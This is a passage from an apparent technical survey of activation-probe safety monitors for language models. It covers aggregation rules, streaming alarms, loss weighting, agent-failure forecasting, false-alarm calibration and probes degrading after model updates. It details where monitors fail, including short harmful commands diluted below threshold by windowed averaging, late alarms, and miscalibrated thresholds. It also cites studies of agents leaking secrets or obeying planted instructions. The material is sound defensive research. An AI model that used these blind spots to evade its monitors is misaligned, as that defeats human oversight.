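According to the paper, softmax and maximum rules rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so technical vocabulary in a harmless question can trigger them. Top-K pooling is meant to require evidence from several parts of the transcript, but its windows overlap. Eight neighboring windows of 16 tokens cover only 23 tokens, so one suspicious sentence can still supply all eight. On Llama, top-K pooling's gain over the plain rolling mean is also smaller than its own variation between runs. Rolling attention is four to nine points worse than the plain rolling mean, which is a more convincing difference.

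These results don't contradict the Gemini study, because the weapons-related exchanges behind them averaged about 3,000 tokens, too short to test how well a rule copes with extreme length. They do suggest that a builder should compare rolling attention with a plain rolling mean before choosing the more complicated rule. Long technical conversations between experts still caused false alarms, even with top-K pooling.

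Hollinsworth and colleagues use a probe that can draw on patterns across tokens, rather than only combining token scores. It compresses each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, then classifies the text from the average of these lists and from how the numbers in them vary together. This could pick up a combination of features that no single token's score reveals. Averages over a whole text can still dilute a short passage, so a probe like this also needs testing on long transcripts.

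### Probes with a learned memory

Alfano and colleagues had long transcripts to train on and used them to learn the aggregation itself. Their probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers, m, and updates each of them at every token:

m_t = (1 − z_t)·m_(t−1) + z_t·c_t

The probe computes the new content c_t and the weight z_t, between 0 and 1, from the current token. An EMA is the special case in which z_t is constant. The probe can learn to set z_t near 0 during routine text, which preserves information from an earlier remark, and near 1 when something important appears. The score at each token is a weighted sum of the memory.

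They compared this design with several others, all trained on the same agent transcripts, which had a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. For every design, an alarm on any token counted as an alarm on the whole transcript. The figures below are partial AUROCs, which cover only false-positive rates up to 10% and again run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

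| Design | Finding harmful passages | Separating harmful from harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned memory | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Full attention between tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Each token scored alone | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention with a fixed query | 0.786 | 0.930 |

The designs differed by only 0.02 when judging whole transcripts. Even scoring each token separately and taking the maximum worked well, although maximum rules had failed badly on Gemini's long harmless prompts. One likely reason is that Alfano and colleagues trained on long transcripts and gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each passage, so the probe learned to give stray tokens low scores.

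The learned memory helped more with finding where the harm was. Fixed-query attention, the kind in the formula above, did worst at this. Its running average covers everything so far, so its score may stay high after a harmful passage has ended. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, fixed-query attention flagged 16.7% of harmless passages in the test, compared with 10.8% for the learned memory. Full attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, came close to the learned memory but needed far more computation. According to Alfano and colleagues' overview of other companies' monitors, OpenAI's probes use fixed-query attention with a decay, which should give old evidence less weight.

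In the synthetic transcripts, all the designs plotted were less accurate on later passages, though the learned memory remained the most accurate. Length may not be the whole cause, because only 29 transcripts had passages after more than 128,000 tokens, and late passages may differ in content from early ones.

Alfano and colleagues also ran the probes on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the longest about a million tokens long. At the same thresholds, the probe with learned memory flagged 0.56% of the sessions, the one that scored each token alone flagged 0.65%, and the one with fixed-query attention flagged 1.62%. Learned memory also had the fewest false alarms in sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, but the longest group had only 339 sessions, too few to establish small differences.

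## Raising an alarm while the response is still being written

Most chatbots show a response while the model is still writing it. If a monitor waits for the response to end, the user may have read the harmful part before the monitor raises an alarm. A streaming monitor updates its verdict with each new token and can stop a response midway. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a text guard that checks a response after each sentence. Stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens on harmful responses, depending on the benchmark.

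A streaming monitor has to judge beginnings, but most training labels describe whole exchanges and don't mark where any harm begins.

### Two exchanges with the same opening

Suppose a user asks how nerve agents affect the body, and the model begins by explaining how nerves signal to muscles. In exchange A, the model then describes how to make a nerve agent, so the label is 1. In exchange B, it then describes first aid, so the label is 0.

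Activations depend only on the text so far, so the opening has the same activations in both exchanges, and any probe must give it the same score p. The simplest way to train the probe is to copy each exchange's label to all of its tokens. An opening token then adds −log p to the loss in A and −log(1 − p) in B, for a total of

−log p − log(1 − p)

This total is 2.41 at p = 0.1 and reaches its minimum of 1.39 at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the opening's score toward 50%, although nothing in the opening is harmful. More generally, training pushes an opening's score toward the share of training exchanges with that opening that are harmful. Training sets also contain far more harm than real traffic. The builder then has to set the threshold above the scores of harmless openings, which makes the monitor slower to react to real harm.

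*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of labels on a monitor that reads activations from Qwen3-8B. With copied labels, the monitor falsely flagged 137 harmless test responses and missed 10 harmful ones. With labels that stay low until the harm begins, it falsely flagged 38 and missed 31. The two versions performed almost equally well when judged only by the score at the last token, so the extra false alarms came from earlier tokens.

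The method needs no human labels for individual tokens. After each pass through the training data, it finds where the monitor's score rose in each harmful response and lowers the labels before that point. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because both versions used a threshold of 0.5. Copied labels inflate early scores, so a higher threshold would also have removed some of the 137 false alarms.

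### Anthropic's training method

Cunningham and colleagues keep the exchange labels but change how the probe learns from them. They first replace each token's total (the probe's output before the sigmoid) with r_t, the rolling mean of the latest 16 totals, so a single stray token has little influence.

Next, they give each position its own weight in the loss:

weight_t = e^(r_t/T) / Σ e^(r_j/T), summed over all positions j

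loss = Σ weight_t · penalty_t

Here penalty_t is the usual penalty for the score σ(r_t) given the exchange's label, and the temperature T is 1. These weights apply only to the training penalties, so the probe still gives a verdict at every token, whereas the softmax weighting in the previous section combined the scores into one verdict.

To see how this helps, suppose each opening and ending is a single position. The shared opening scores 0 (a probability of 50%), A's harmful ending scores +3 and B's harmless ending scores −3. If we treat the positions' weights as fixed during a training step, the step pushes each position's score by its weight times the difference between its label and its probability.

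| Exchange | Weight of the opening | Weight of the ending | Push on the opening's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.02 |
| B, harmless | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.48 |

The two pushes would cancel if the weights were equal, and the opening's probability would stay at 50%. With these weights, the downward push is about 20 times as strong as the upward one, because the opening is the least suspicious part of A but the most suspicious part of B. Even when the opening's score has fallen to −3, a probability of 5%, the downward push is ten times as strong.

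The weights must depend on the signed value of r_t, not its absolute value. Otherwise, a confident "harmless" score on the opening of A would get a large weight, and the loss would penalize the probe for scoring it correctly.

When the monitor is in use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window. Cunningham and colleagues made this change for convenience and did not try training with an EMA. An EMA closely matches a window of M tokens if its newest token has a weight of α = 2/(M + 1), because both averages then use evidence of the same average age and reduce independent noise equally. For a window of 16 tokens, α is about 0.12. The weight of 0.5 in the earlier EMA probes corresponds to a window of only three tokens.

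### What the ablation measured

Cunningham and colleagues trained four versions of the probe: with neither change to training, with the window alone, with the weighted loss alone, and with both. They compared attack success rates on the red-team exchanges they had used to compare layers, again with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Each change alone lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. Because all versions had the same refusal rate on WildChat, a difference in thresholds can't explain this result, though it might explain the result of the ADTGuard comparison.

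The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far. That loss resembles how a streaming monitor works, since one high score is enough to stop a response, but each training step adjusts only the highest-scoring position, which can make learning difficult. The combination also beat a loss that shifted gradually from the current score to the highest score. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

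None of these tests measured how early the alarm came, because a flag anywhere in the exchange counted as a success.

### Training a monitor to forecast

Another option is to give the early tokens better labels. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) does this for a text guard. Given an opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must", four language models write four continuations each. A judge model scores the harm in each completed response, and the average of the 16 scores becomes the label. A neutral word like "The" gets a low label if most continuations are harmless, even if the original response was harmful. Copying the full response's label to every token would lead to the same forecast if the training data contained many endings for each opening, but usually there is only one.

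*AERIC* (2026) uses a probe on activations to predict whether harmful text is about to begin. Stopping responses based on any forecast can cut off some that would have turned out fine. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 0.6 probability of harm, four in ten such responses would have been harmless.

Labeling the tokens directly avoids this guesswork. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with token-level labels. But a guard trained on detailed labels can still overfit to the meaning of individual words, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports of Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

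### Why a false alarm costs more midway

When a monitor reviews finished transcripts, a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and the user may never notice. A false alarm from a streaming monitor that blocks responses cuts off the rest of a legitimate answer, perhaps in the middle of a sentence.

A streaming monitor also has less information than a reviewer who reads the finished response. If a model restates a dangerous request and then refuses it, the monitor may stop the response before the refusal.

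Anthropic's weighted loss takes this into account. In a harmless exchange with 1,000 positions, 999 might have an average score of −4 and one might have +4, which would be a false alarm. That false alarm would have 0.1% of the weight in the loss if all positions counted equally, but it has 75% with the exponential weights.

Kavumba and colleagues instead require two unsafe verdicts in a row before they count a response as flagged. Their largest guard still flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless responses chosen to resemble harmful ones.

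### What to keep between tokens

A streaming monitor doesn't need to store past activations. It can score each one, update a few numbers and discard it.

| Rule | Kept between tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | The running average | 1 |
| Mean of 16 tokens | The previous 15 scores | 15 |
| Plain attention, ten heads | A running average and a running sum for each head | 20 |
| Rolling attention, ten heads and ten tokens | Two numbers per head for each of the previous nine tokens | 180 |
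| Learned memory in the Beam probe | The memory itself | 128 |

Each new token changes the attention weights of all the earlier tokens by the same factor, so the weighted average over those earlier tokens stays the same. Kramár and colleagues use this fact to derive the running update given in the previous section, which keeps an average R and a sum Z of the terms e^(q·y) for each head. For example, if Z = 4 and R = −3, a new token with a term of 12 and a value of 5 changes Z to 16 and R to (4 × (−3) + 12 × 5) / 16 = 3. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while memory use stays constant.

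In practice, Z can become too large for the computer to represent. A single term of e^90 already exceeds the range of a standard 32-bit number. Kramár and colleagues therefore store ℓ = log Z and update it as

ℓ_new = m + log(e^(ℓ−m) + e^(c−m))

where c is q·y for the new token and m is the larger of ℓ and c. Neither exponent is ever above zero, so the terms can't overflow. The new token's share of the average is then e^(c − ℓ_new).

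This shortcut works because the query q is fixed. It doesn't work for probes with several layers of attention, which have to keep information about each earlier token.

Long prompts can also be a problem for monitors with a learned memory, which normally process tokens one after another. *Kelp* (2025) summarizes the prompt once to set the initial memory, then updates it only for response tokens, because stepping through a 32,000-token prompt would be impractical.

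### How many harmful tokens get through

Smoothing delays the alarm. Suppose harmless tokens score a, harmful ones score b, and the threshold is θ. After k harmful tokens, a window of M tokens has the average

(k·b + (M − k)·a) / M

This average exceeds the threshold once k > M·(θ − a)/(b − a). With a = −4, b = +6 and θ = 0, as in the earlier examples, k must be more than 0.4M. A window of 10 therefore raises the alarm at the fifth harmful token, and a window of 16 at the seventh. If harmful tokens score only +2, the delay is longer:

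| Rule | Harmful tokens score +6 | Harmful tokens score +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 10 | 5th token | 7th token |
| Window of 16 | 7th token | 11th token |
| EMA with weight 0.12 | 5th token | 9th token |
| EMA with weight 0.5 | 1st token | 2nd token |

The fast EMA reacts immediately for the same reason it raises false alarms on stray words. A stricter threshold also adds delay. With θ = 4 and harmful tokens scoring +6, the 10-token window needs 9 harmful tokens to raise an alarm, and the 16-token window needs 13.

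Seven tokens are roughly five English words, a small part of a recipe several hundred words long. But a harmful passage shorter than the delay never raises an alarm. With a window of 16, a one-word answer that names a missing ingredient could go undetected.

The system can make up for the alarm's delay by showing the user text 16 tokens behind the model. Once 16 harmful tokens in a row fill the averaging window, the average reflects only their scores, so the alarm comes before the user sees any of them. At 50 tokens per second, the text appears about a third of a second late.

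The monitor's own computation also adds time. Wei and colleagues' monitor, which has about 16 million parameters and checks every token before release, added 2.3 milliseconds per token. This increased the time for a 1,024-token response from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. A linear probe requires much less computation.

These calculations assume that the probe recognizes harm immediately, but sometimes the harm becomes clear only several words later. Kavumba and colleagues measured the whole delay on 813 harmful responses in which the sentence where the harm begins is marked. Their guard flagged 92.6% by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Both guards missed more responses than they flagged late. However, the harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the responses, so the test provides little evidence about harm that emerges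 late in a long answer.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

If a monitor stops a harmful text halfway, the user gets only half of it. An agent's command, however, has no effect until it runs, so the monitor can use all of the agent's reasoning and the whole command, as long as it raises the alarm before the command runs.

Smoothing can still make the monitor miss this deadline, because commands are often short. Suppose an agent writes harmless-looking reasoning that scores −4 per token, followed by a six-token command to delete a database that scores +6 per token. The average over a 16-token window reaches only (36 − 40) / 16 = −0.25, so no alarm sounds. With a 10-token window, it reaches +2. A system that holds each command until the monitor has finished could also average the command's tokens separately, so that earlier text doesn't dilute their scores.

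An alarm about an agent may also come too late to be useful, even if it comes before the run ends. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of first alarms on four agent benchmarks. Its monitor reads text records of an agent's steps instead of activations, and it predicts task failure rather than misbehavior. An alarm counts only if it comes before the last step. The lead is the fraction of the run that remains at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

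Separate versions were trained to predict failure within a set number of steps or at any later point. Their thresholds were meant to flag 10% of successful runs and actually flagged 7 to 12%.

| Benchmark | Failure within 3 steps: caught | Lead | Failure at any point: caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 0.04 | 66% | 0.40 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 0.17 | 88% | 0.55 |
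| SkillsBench (various skills) | 74% | 0.06 | 70% | 0.56 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 0.22 | 88% | 0.62 |

Detection rates alone would be misleading here. A simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead was only 0.04 to 0.08. In a customer-service run of average length, that means the alarm comes about one step before the end.

The long leads in the last column may partly reflect task difficulty. Every test task also appears in the training data, so the monitor could be raising early alarms because it has learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured the monitor's performance on unseen tasks.

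Lead also measures the distance to the end of the run, but an agent may do its damage long before then. If it deletes a database at step 5 of 20, an alarm at step 8 has a lead of 0.6 but comes three steps after the deletion. A test of a safety monitor should therefore report how often the alarm comes before the first irreversible action.

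## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones with a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

If a share π of all exchanges is harmful, the monitor catches a share d of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then

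share of alarms that are real = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

When harm is this rare, the false-positive rate has to be tiny before a typical alarm means much:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume detection stays at 90% as the threshold rises. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system, which combines a probe with a second check, flagged 0.05% of traffic.

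Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in deployment. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a probe on an agent that holds a secret while a second agent presses it to reveal the secret over up to 20 rounds. The probe reads the agent's activations before each model call produces any text. It caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. About 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks, but leaks made up 2% of the test calls. If only one call in 10,000 leaked a secret, 0.15% of alarms would be real at the same error rates.

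### What counts as one alarm

A false-positive rate also means little without its alarm unit, which is what alarms are counted per, such as a model call or a task. An agent may make 20 model calls to finish one task, and each call is another chance for a false alarm.

If a harmless call raises an alarm with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. If the calls are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the monitor flags the harmless task with probability

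1 − (1 − p)^n

| Rate per check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

If a service flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a user who has 200 such exchanges a month has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once that month. A company that suspends accounts after a single alarm would therefore need a much lower false alarm rate than one that only declines to answer.

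Checks within a task are rarely independent, because each call sees much of the same text as the one before. Gao notes that without any assumption about the correlation, the task's false-alarm rate can lie anywhere from p to n·p (or 1, if that is lower). It equals p if all the calls in a task get the same verdict, and n·p if no task gets more than one alarm. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%.

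In Raghav's episodes where the agent kept the secret, it made a median of 23 scored calls. At a 5% false-alarm rate per call, independent checks would flag about 69% of such episodes, but the probe flagged 59%. Raghav attributes the gap to alarms that cluster in the same episodes, though differences in episode length could also explain part of it. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would have interrupted most harmless episodes.

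A builder can avoid guessing how correlated the scores within a task are by calibrating on whole tasks. If any single score above the threshold raises an alarm, the monitor flags a harmless task exactly when that task's highest score is above the threshold. So the builder records the highest score from each harmless task and uses those scores to set the threshold.

The probe catches fewer leaks at the stricter threshold. When Raghav raised the threshold until the probe flagged about one harmless episode in 20, it caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Even this result is somewhat favorable, because Raghav chose the threshold using the test episodes, to show the trade-off. With a threshold chosen on its own training episodes, the probe flagged 29% of harmless test episodes instead of about 5%, probably because a probe separates its training examples better than new ones.

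The right unit for counting false alarms depends on what an alarm does. The rate per call gives the workload if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, while the rate per task matters if an alarm halts the agent. Alfano and colleagues calibrated on whole transcripts because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. They first set separate thresholds for the user's text and the model's text so that each flagged the same share of harmless passages. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts raised any alarm.

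### High AUROC with few detections

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at strict thresholds, as the AgentDojo probe described earlier did. For example, a monitor might score 8% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the rest below every harmful case. Its AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases would have to lie above every harmful score, so the monitor would catch nothing. A second monitor that scores 84% of harmful cases above all harmless ones and ranks the rest at random would also have an AUROC of 0.92, but it could catch at least 84% of harmful cases with no false alarms.

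In a study of alarm policies published in October 2026, Gao looked for this problem in four settings. In each one, Gao fitted monitors on one part of the data, set thresholds on separate harmless cases for maximum acceptable false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, and measured the results on test cases.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
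| High-stakes requests | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail a task in a web browser | 0.874 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with features of the text. The AgentDojo row is for the monitor that averages activations, and the last row is for one that uses activations alone.

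Gao had required at least 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. On high-stakes requests, the threshold for the 5% budget flagged only 0.7% of harmless test cases. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for calibration, and with so few, a threshold must be very strict to give confidence that it stays within the budget. More calibration data would probably have allowed a looser threshold and more detections. For refusals, Gao had 372 cases. The activation-only monitor caught 71.9% with the cautious threshold and 74.8% with a looser one aimed directly at 5%, so most of its misses came from harmful and harmless cases with similar scores.

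On AgentDojo, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, the last-token activation monitor flagged 18.7% of harmless cases. A monitor that used only visible text flagged 20.0%, as did one that combined text and activations. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had about a 0.2% chance of flagging that many. The scores apparently shifted because the two sets contained different user tasks. The problem isn't specific to activations, since the text-only monitor had it too.

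The AgentDojo sample is too small to give precise rates. The 18.7% is 14 of 75 harmless cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 29%. The alarm unit is also unusual, because each case groups ten attempts at the same task and counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt raises an alarm. In 31 cases, there were both harmful and harmless attempts, so those cases count as both harmful and harmless.

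A product that runs each task once would have different error rates. When Gao recalculated the results for each of the ten attempts separately, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from zero to 96%. The study is therefore good evidence that a threshold can miss its target badly, but weak evidence about how often this would happen with a deployed monitor.

Activations can still help raise alarms. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text features increased detection from 37.7% to 64.2% on high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% on refusals.

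Developers can also train a monitor for the low false-positive rates that matter. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank cases well only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms, so choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the worse monitor for that budget. The gain wasn't reliable, since a version trained for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

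### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A monitor that flags none of 50 harmless cases may still have a false-positive rate of 5%, because a monitor with that rate would flag none of them 7.7% of the time. Certifying a threshold means showing, with a stated confidence, that its false-positive rate does not exceed the allowed limit.

Suppose a builder collects m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Let α be the budget. The threshold is too low only if none of the m cases came from the top α of harmless scores. Each case misses that top share with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this risk at or below δ, the builder needs

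(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses in the second line because log(1 − α) is negative. For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, so m must be at least 58.4, which rounds up to 59 cases.

| Budget | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

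At 95% confidence, the minimum number of normal examples needed to certify a false-alarm budget is roughly three divided by the budget. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to factory inspection and calculates that 150 normal items can certify a budget of 2% but not 1%. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within 1%.

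The minimum forces the builder to use the highest score, which may be an extreme outlier. With more cases, a lower threshold qualifies. The r-th highest score is safe if a monitor whose true rate was α would flag fewer than r of the m cases with probability at most δ:

Σ C(m, j)·α^j·(1 − α)^(m−j) ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. For a 5% budget, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score with 69 cases, but could set it at the second-highest with 100 and the twelfth-highest with 372. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless cases, too few for either budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm and its false-positive rate was zero.

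The calibration cases must be independent, and a dataset often contains far fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Gao's test data for ST-WebAgentBench included 2,237 scored moments but only 28 independent harmless tasks. Paraphrases of one prompt or a hundred messages from one user would inflate the count in the same way. The cases must also come from the same distribution as the traffic. Gao's 10% threshold for AgentDojo had a certified upper limit of 8.9% but still flagged 18.7%. The certificate covers only false alarms, so a monitor can satisfy it without catching any harm.

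A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare thresholds that meet a budget with high confidence and thresholds that meet it on average over many possible calibration sets. For the average guarantee, they require

n/(n + 1) · (share of n harmless cases flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ budget

If the threshold is set at the highest calibration score, 19 calibration cases are enough to meet a 5% false alarm budget on average across calibration sets. But a builder has only one set, and there is about a 38% chance that the threshold it gives has a true false alarm rate above 5%. That risk may be acceptable when an alarm only triggers another check, but not when it blocks a user.

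Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on scores from text classifiers and counted an output as flagged if any step raised an alarm. False alarms stayed within budget on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, where the calibration and test data came from the same source. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier than statistical tests that tracked how scores changed over time.

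### Stating what each error costs

A false-alarm budget doesn't account for how much a missed attack matters. Kramár and colleagues include this in their error measure, which gives a weight of 50 to ordinary false alarms, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives. They explain that attacks are very rare, that the monitor should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, and that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

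Taken at face value, the weights mean that one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is worthwhile only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. To see what this implies about single cases, let N_b and N_h be the numbers of harmless and harmful exchanges, and c_f and c_m the costs of one false alarm and one missed attack. The total cost is

N_b · (false-positive rate) · c_f + N_h · (false-negative rate) · c_m

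The weights of 50 and 5 match this formula if N_b·c_f is ten times N_h·c_m. With 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, N_b is about 100,000 times N_h, so one missed attack must be as bad as 10,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would imply that one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Working backward like this is a good way to check weights picked by feel.

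Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised the weight because the monitors missed too many attacks. For their selected design, the change increased false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7% and reduced misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. The higher false alarm rate would add about 50,000 false alarms per 10 million ordinary short prompts.

The weight given to hard negatives did not affect Gemini's threshold, because the validation data used to set the threshold contained no hard negatives. The weight affected only the scores used to compare the finished monitors. A builder who wants to protect security professionals from false alarms has to include their requests in the data used to set the threshold.

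Weighted errors also avoid a problem with strict limits on the false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used such limits and found the results confusing, since a tiny change in scores could push a monitor over the limit. But a weighted error lets false alarms increase whenever that reduces misses enough, while a review team can handle only so many. A practical compromise is to limit false alarms to what the team can review, then use the weighted error to choose among the monitors that stay within that limit.

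### A calibration procedure

Suppose a coding service runs 200,000 agent tasks a day. Each alarm pauses the task until someone reviews it, and the staff can review 100 alarms a day.

1. **Choose the unit.** An alarm pauses a task, so the unit is the task, and its score is the highest score at any point in it.
2. **Set the budget.** A hundred alarms in 200,000 tasks is 0.05%.
3. **Calibrate on recent traffic.** The minimum for this budget is 5,990 harmless tasks. With 20,000, drawn at random and no more than one per user, the threshold can be the fifth-highest score instead of the highest.
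4. **Measure detection at that threshold**, on harmful tasks that played no part in training. If it is too low, the service needs a better probe or more reviewers.
5. **Check each user group**, such as security firms, students and speakers of different languages.
6. **Recalibrate after each model update**, and whenever the alarm rate changes without an obvious reason.

Recent traffic is unlabeled and may include a few harmful tasks. This matters little when harm is rare. If one task in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 20,000 has only about an 18% chance of containing any. But a harmful task would probably have one of the highest scores and push the threshold up, so someone should read the top-scoring tasks before setting it. That takes an hour or two, because only the few highest scores determine the threshold.

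### Why a borrowed threshold fails

Many studies calibrate on public chat data. Apollo Research set the threshold of its deception probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Using public data makes studies easier to compare, but the threshold may flag a different share of messages even in another collection of chats. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes several monitors set to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of chatbot conversations. Keeping the rate at 1% on LMSYS-Chat-1M required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2 to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

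Differences between kinds of work are larger. Alfano and colleagues' 5% threshold flagged 5.4% of harmless transcripts in their main test, 0.56% of real coding sessions, and 5.7% of 750 harmless security requests. The low rate on coding sessions is expected, because the validation transcripts were deliberately difficult. But a builder who looked only at coding sessions would underestimate the burden of false alarms on security staff by a factor of about ten.

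An overall false alarm rate can almost completely hide a high rate in one group. If 1% of a service's tasks come from security firms and the monitor flags 5.7% of those, they add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate. On AgentDojo, Gao found that the text monitor's only two false alarms at the 5% budget both came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. The overall rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Slack tasks was 14.3%. That figure is very uncertain because there were only 14 harmless Slack cases. Certifying a 5% budget for one group with 95% confidence takes 59 independent harmless cases from that group. Certifying ten groups at once with the same overall confidence takes 104 from each.

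### Monitors that go stale

A model update changes the activations that the probe reads, while the probe's weights stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this ruins a probe. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and unsafe requests as opposed to similar but harmless ones. Duan then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes at six layers, with five versions of each probe.

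Some updates quantized a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on new examples.

| Update | Combinations tested | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

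Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's behavior the same, and it apparently leaves most of the activations' structure in place too. How much a probe degraded also depended on what it was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information, but for only 8% of those for unsafe requests.

Small drops in AUROC again came with larger losses in detection at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes requests, the figures were 0.014 and nearly 12 points. These comparisons hold the false-positive rate fixed, but a service that keeps its old threshold after an update may also get a different number of false alarms.

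The information usually remains in the activations after the update. Duan retrained probes on the new activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, though the new probes read the property along a somewhat different direction.

That allows a simple repair without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabeled texts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one, and then applied the old probe to A·x instead of x. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which was Duan's lenient standard for success. Some targets recovered much more. For example, probes for personal information returned to AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. A repaired probe still needs a new threshold, because its scores on harmless traffic may have shifted.

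Both models are small, and LoRA changes a model less than the training between two commercial releases does. The probes also read only the end of the prompt. In 12 additional cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for the matching prompt probes, so monitors that read responses may degrade faster.

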